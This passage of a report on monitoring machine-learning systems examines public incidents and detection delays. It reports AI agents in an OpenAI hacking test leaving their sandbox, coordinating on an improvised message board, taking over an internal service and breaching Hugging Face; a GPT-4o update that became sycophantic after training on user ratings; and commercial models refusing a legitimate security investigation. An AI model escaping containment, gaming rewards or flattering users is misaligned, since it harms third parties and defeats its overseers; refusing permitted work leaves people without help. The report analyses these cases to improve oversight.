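The drawback of requiring both signals is that they will detect the same fault only 64% of the time. They are also unlikely to be fully independent, because an advertising campaign could affect both the data and the predictions. The rule suits minor faults better than dangerous ones. If a chatbot has disclosed a customer's balance, the lender should investigate without waiting for a second signal.

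Engineers can dismiss harmless alerts more quickly when they know about business events that affect the data. Business analysts at some of the companies knew about sales campaigns or supply problems that explained a change, but the engineers had to ask them each time. A shared calendar of such events would replace some of those conversations, though an event's timing would not prove that it caused the change.

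### Why unclear ownership delays repairs

A fault often starts in one team's part of a system and shows up in another's. At one company in the focus groups, a data team tested the tables it supplied, and the machine-learning engineers relied on those tests. Elsewhere, an engineer noticed that his model was processing far fewer cases than usual and found that another part of the system had stopped sending one of the inputs.

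Another team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that loaded its source data. The company recorded each version of its settings but didn't automatically compare when settings changed with when the readings moved, so the investigators had to piece this information together by hand.

At a different company, a filter wrongly excluded a quarter of the data, and the team took a few months to notice. By contrast, a team with an automatically generated map of its data processing noticed that the number of cases had fallen and quickly found the filter responsible. These stories show what kinds of information can shorten the search, but they don't provide average repair times, because people tend to remember unusually long or satisfying investigations.

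Sending an alert to more people can make a response less likely. Suppose an engineer who alone is responsible for a monitor acts on 60% of its real alerts. The company then sends the alerts to three teams, and each acts on only 20% because it expects the others to respond. If the teams decide independently, at least one will act on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the alerts, down from 60%.

Teams may also disagree about whether a model is faulty. In two of the focus-group sessions, data scientists considered a model correct if its predictions matched the true frequency of an event, while business staff wanted it to trigger a certain number of actions. The lender could face the same conflict. A prediction that 5.1% of its new applicants will default is accurate if 5.1% do. But if the head of lending has promised to approve 80% of applicants and the model's scores now lead the lender to approve only 70%,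 she will think the model is failing.

Someone therefore has to be responsible for the target as well as the alert. Naveed and colleagues recommend that organisations name who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts, who can change its settings and who can approve a response. When a fault involves several teams, one person should coordinate the investigation.

At the lender, the engineer who receives the alert about predicted defaults cannot correct the credit bureau's data or stop the company from lending. Her instructions should name someone on the data team who can contact the bureau and a manager who can pause automatic decisions. Each needs a deputy, and the lender should update the names when people change jobs.

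## Incidents and what the monitoring showed at the time

Incident reports usually give dates, so they rely less on memory than interviews do. They can record when a fault began, what the operator's measures showed while it lasted, who noticed it and how long the repair took. Someone often notices a problem weeks before the organisation accepts that it has one, and that interval accounts for most of the delay in several of the cases below.

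### GPT-4o: good test results and uneasy testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the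 favourable results against the testers' vague unease, and it decided to launch based on the results.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get more of them whether or not its answers are better, an example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

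Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It therefore took three days to recognize the problem and about five to repair it completely. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users complained widely before the rollback. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching but doesn't say which signal convinced staff, so the public may have noticed the problem first.

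Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version before launch. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when the A/B tests look good.

That last rule would also block some good updates. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 18 good ones, so an objection would be right only 31% of the time. Blocking could still be sensible, since delaying a good update for a week does less harm than giving a bad one to 500 million people. But we can't tell from the GPT-4o case how often testers are right, because companies don't usually publish reports on updates that testers objected to but that caused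 no trouble.

### A habit that no metric flagged

A smaller OpenAI case took much longer to resolve. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

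With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and a second analysis split the figures by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the other responses. During training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the habit, and removed the reward. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. Staff noticed the habit at once in early testing and added an instruction to suppress it.

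No test score fell and no training measure jumped, so alert thresholds on those metrics would not have caught the goblins. The November check worked because a researcher had named the words in advance. Software could instead compare the frequency of every word between two versions of a model. But this would raise many false alarms, just as testing many inputs for drift does, and someone would still have to decide which words mattered.

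### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, three separate faults worsened some answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the dates.

| Fault | Began | First fix or rollback | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Answers contained stray foreign characters or broken code | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
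| Some models, including Claude Haiku 3.5, sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9 or 10 days |

Some customers waited longer for a fix. The routing fix did not reach the last third-party platform until 18 September. Anthropic used a rollback to remove the third fault from another model, Claude Opus 3, on 12 September, after users reported problems.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. According to its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic opened the incident in the week before one of the log's early entries. The programmer Willison (2025) linked to the log on 9 September, which suggests that the incident was opened at the start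 of that month. Anthropic therefore took between three and four weeks to recognise the problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concludes that the faults went unnoticed inside the company for too long.

The early complaints understandably did not stand out, since the routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. Suppose a service has 100,000 users a day, of whom 200 normally complain. A fault that affects 800 users and prompts an extra 2% of them to complain adds 16 complaints. Chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 14, so nobody would notice 16 more. Over ten days the extra complaints add up to 160, while the standard deviation of the total is about 45, and a running total such as CUSUM would probably catch them. Complaints also rise after product launches and news stories, so the signal would be less clear in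 practice.

Anthropic's own tests missed the faults too. The company normally runs standard tests and safety checks and releases changes to small canary groups first. It says these steps did not catch the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still pass a test. It also says that the test results were noisy and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported.

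The fault was harder to detect because it affected few requests at first. Suppose the right servers give a good answer 90% of the time and the wrong ones 60%. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, the share of good answers falls by 0.24 percentage points. To have an even chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, a team would have to grade about 120,000 answers from before the fall and as many from after it. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. At that rate, about 360 answers from each period would be enough. If the team had graded answers separately for each type of server, a few dozen from each would usually have revealed the gap from the first day.

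The share of requests also understates how many people were affected by the fault. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others got none. This explains why the complaints seemed contradictory.

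Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on its live systems, and build tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

### Coding assistants, with and without a single cause

Complaints about quality do not always come from one large fault. OpenAI launched a new model for Codex, its coding assistant, on 15 September 2025, and over the following weeks more users complained publicly that Codex was performing worse. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics supported the complaints. OpenAI investigated anyway, about six weeks after the launch, with a team that worked on nothing else for a week.

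The team found several small problems. Older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. A software bug made Codex switch languages in the middle of a sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex summarises a long conversation when it runs out of room, then continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that accuracy fell as the number of summaries in a session grew, and a growing share of sessions contained them. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex than before.

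Some of the decline may therefore have been real for the people who complained, although the model had not changed, because more sessions relied on summaries and users' set-ups had become more complicated. The change in set-ups is closer to input drift than to a fault. Usage figures also proved useful in a way the main metrics did not. Once OpenAI had linked repeated summaries to lower accuracy, a rise in the share of sessions with them became a reason to expect worse answers, even though that share does not measure user satisfaction.

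Tibo's team could not determine when the decline began, so the delay cannot be calculated. The investigation improved the evidence available for future incidents. A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the set-up that customers used.

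Anthropic had a comparable episode in the spring of 2026. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the quality complaints to three changes in products such as Claude Code, all made outside the model.

| Change | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model thinks | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
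| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, within days of the first change. As in the previous year, it had trouble separating them from normal variation, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic had already ended two of the changes when Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) appeared on 14 April, and it introduced the third two days later.

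The three changes escaped detection for different reasons. Before lowering the thinking setting, Anthropic correctly measured that answers would be slightly less capable and waits much shorter, but it misjudged which of the two its users preferred. The change would have looked like an improvement on a usage dashboard because delays fell.

The bug that deleted reasoning got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' daily use. It affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. But the bug probably showed up in the usage figures. Anthropic believes that it made the system reprocess text it would normally have stored, and that this is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A usage dashboard can show this kind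 of unexplained rise in a typical session's usage on the first day.

The instruction to keep answers short had gone through weeks of testing without any fall in scores. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

The remedies promised in 2025 might not have caught these faults, because Anthropic found that its API was unaffected, and tests run directly on the API would have shown nothing wrong. Its new remedies therefore concern the product around the model. More employees will use exactly the version that customers have. Anthropic will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and it will release changes that might make answers worse gradually, after a waiting period.

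### Missing data at an insurer

Nirvana, an insurer, uses models to score risk, and a pricing system turns the scores into premiums. For most quotes, no person checks the result. Harjani (2026), in *We're Not Just Monitoring Input Data. We're Monitoring What the Models Output*, reports that a fault in an outside data source removed more than a year of past risk data from the calculation without triggering an alert. Harjani does not say when the fault began or how long it took to find.

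A shortened history can pass most input checks. Suppose a customer made six claims in the past two years, and 13 months of records disappear, leaving two claims. Two is a valid number of claims, and no field is empty or in the wrong format, but the customer now looks safer and might get a lower premium. The lender's credit bureau caused a similar problem when it switched from months to years.

The company first repaired the source and added checks to all its outside data. It then started to monitor the scores themselves, in three ways:

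- It compares the current distribution of scores with a baseline.
- It checks that scores fall within a valid range and that enough customers have one.
- It checks that a customer whose data has not changed gets nearly the same score on consecutive days.

Comparing each customer's scores on consecutive days is a good addition to the drift tests in earlier sections because it does not depend on the mix of customers. If a year of history vanished overnight, scores would jump for people whose circumstances had not changed. But if the history disappeared one day at a time, each daily change might be too small to notice, and the comparison with a fixed baseline would be more likely to catch the loss.

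Harjani credits the new checks with finding three problems that input monitoring would have missed. This is a company's claim about its own tool, and it comes without a count of false alarms. Harjani acknowledges that the checks cannot show whether a plausible score is correct, which still requires comparing the score with the customer's eventual outcome.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Both companies published accounts, which show how each company's monitoring performed during the incident.

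OpenAI set out the sequence of warnings in its technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and also saw agents reach the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious network traffic | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
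| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that someone had taken control of the service, shut it down and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff investigated, stopped the test, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI identified the connection 12 days after the agents regained access and 55 days after the first observation in May.

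OpenAI's monitors raised alarms, and people investigated them. But the test was supposed to make models attack things, which gave staff a ready explanation for suspicious traffic. The findings also did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents, who in early July did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alarms as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

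OpenAI (2026) gave a more favourable impression in its first public account on 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report only partly supports this. There was an internal alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier, and OpenAI confirmed the link by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. The alerts from June and early July appeared only in the August report.

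METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Their analysis therefore does not cover the earlier warnings, for which OpenAI's own account is the main evidence.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion more quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's software looks for anomalies in security records and uses a language model to separate serious signals from everyday noise. Several of those signals together revealed the intrusion. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered the live systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. So detection took about two days at most,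 and it did not depend on a warning from OpenAI or on knowing who the intruder was.

This is the best-documented case of early detection among these incidents, though the agents had already reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

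Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events for its investigation, but the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

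OpenAI's most important remedy changes the response to severe alerts, which now page someone at any hour. If the staff who receive an alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to continue the 27 June test, which went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation, who can stop a test, and who must approve a restart.

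OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write before they act to more of its training and testing. It calculates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came more than a day before the breach. Paging the team earlier would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents.

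Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during pre-release tests.

### Comparing the delays

The table below measures delays from the start of the fault unless it gives another starting point.

| Case | Type of trouble | First source of warning | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unexpected output | Expert testers, before launch | 3 days to recognition, about 5 to full rollback |
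| Claude sent to wrong servers, August 2025 | Unexpected output | Users | 3 to 4 weeks to recognition, 30 days to first fix |
| Two later Claude faults, August 2025 | Unexpected output | Users, at least for Opus 3 | 8 to 18 days to rollback, depending on the model |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Small faults and changed use | Users | No clear start; about 6 weeks from model launch to investigation |
| Goblins, November 2025 | Unexpected output | Users and a safety researcher | About 4 months from first measurement to removal of the main cause |
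| Claude Code thinking setting, March 2026 | Unpopular trade-off | Users | 34 days to reversal |
| Claude Code deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Unexpected output | Users | 15 days to fix |
| Claude Code short answers, April 2026 | Unexpected output | Broader tests, during an investigation that users had prompted | 4 days to reversal |
| Insurer's missing history, reported August 2026 | Faulty input data | Not published | Not published |
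| OpenAI's agents, seen at OpenAI, May–July 2026 | Unexpected actions and a security breach | Internal team, then automatic alerts | 55 days from first observation to the link with Hugging Face |
| The same agents, seen at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Security breach | Automatic anomaly detection | About 2 days from entry to loss of access |

Failed requests are much easier to deal with because software can count them without knowing what a good answer looks like. OpenAI's *Elevated Codex Error Rate* (2026) records a fault that the company began investigating at 09:01 on 27 January and declared resolved at 11:03. For most of the faults in the table, nobody had a comparable measure.

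Most of the incidents began when the operator itself changed a training reward, a server setting, a default or an instruction, and none is a clear case of concept drift. Operators know when they make such changes, and a display that marked each one on the same time axis as complaints, costs and test scores would have narrowed the search for the cause in several of these cases. Anthropic, for instance, saw complaints jump on 29 August 2025 but did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

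In each case, people had an early warning and spent the delay deciding whether to believe it, so more sensitive detectors would have made less difference than the long delays suggest. OpenAI's testers were uneasy before GPT-4o went out, Anthropic was looking into complaints within days of its first change in March 2026, and OpenAI's staff had seen the agents misbehave in May.

Customers of a hosted model usually learn even less. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) opened with a notice that the company was investigating a potential issue with three parts of its API. Customers could not tell from the notice whether answers had become slower, less accurate or unavailable. The lender would do better to rerun its own tests when such a notice appears.

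### Why published incidents are a biased sample

The table cannot show whether users usually notice faults before monitors do, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and that the organisation then chose, or had, to describe in public. Public complaints add to the pressure to explain. Anthropic says in its 2025 report that it does not usually share so much technical detail, and did so because of the scope and complexity of the faults.

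The effect can be large. A hypothetical company has 100 faults in a year. Its monitors catch 80 before customers notice, customers notice 15 first, and nobody finds the other five. The company publishes reports on nine of the faults that customers noticed first (60%) and four of those its monitors caught (5%). Customers gave the first warning in nine of the 13 reports, or 69%, although the monitors caught 80% of all faults.

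Published delays also tend to overstate the typical delay, because a fault that lasts for weeks annoys more people than one that lasts a day and so is more likely to be reported. If half of all faults last one day, half last 30, and the chance of a public report is proportional to duration, the true average is 15.5 days. The average among published faults is about 29 days, because 30 out of 31 of them are 30-day faults.

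Monitoring also looks better than it is because the five faults that nobody found appear in no report. Such faults are probably not spread evenly across industries. Programmers who use a coding assistant all day can tell when it gets worse, and they compare notes online. Someone wrongly refused a loan sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with. It is therefore unsurprising that eight of the eleven rows come from chatbots and coding assistants, and the lack of similar reports about loan models is not evidence that they fail less often.

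One disclosure can also lead to others. Anthropic and Meta spoke about their own models' break-ins after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. The news may have prompted them to search their records, or made silence harder to defend. Either way, the number of such reports in the summer of 2026 is a poor guide to whether break-ins had become more common.

These reports are good evidence of what kinds of failure can occur and how particular warnings went unheeded, but they cannot provide a detection rate or a typical delay. An operator can measure both for its own systems by logging every fault, including those its monitors caught within minutes, and recording when each one started, first triggered a warning, was recognized and was repaired. The log would still omit faults that nobody noticed, so the operator would also need to check random samples of normal days and plant some faults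 deliberately.
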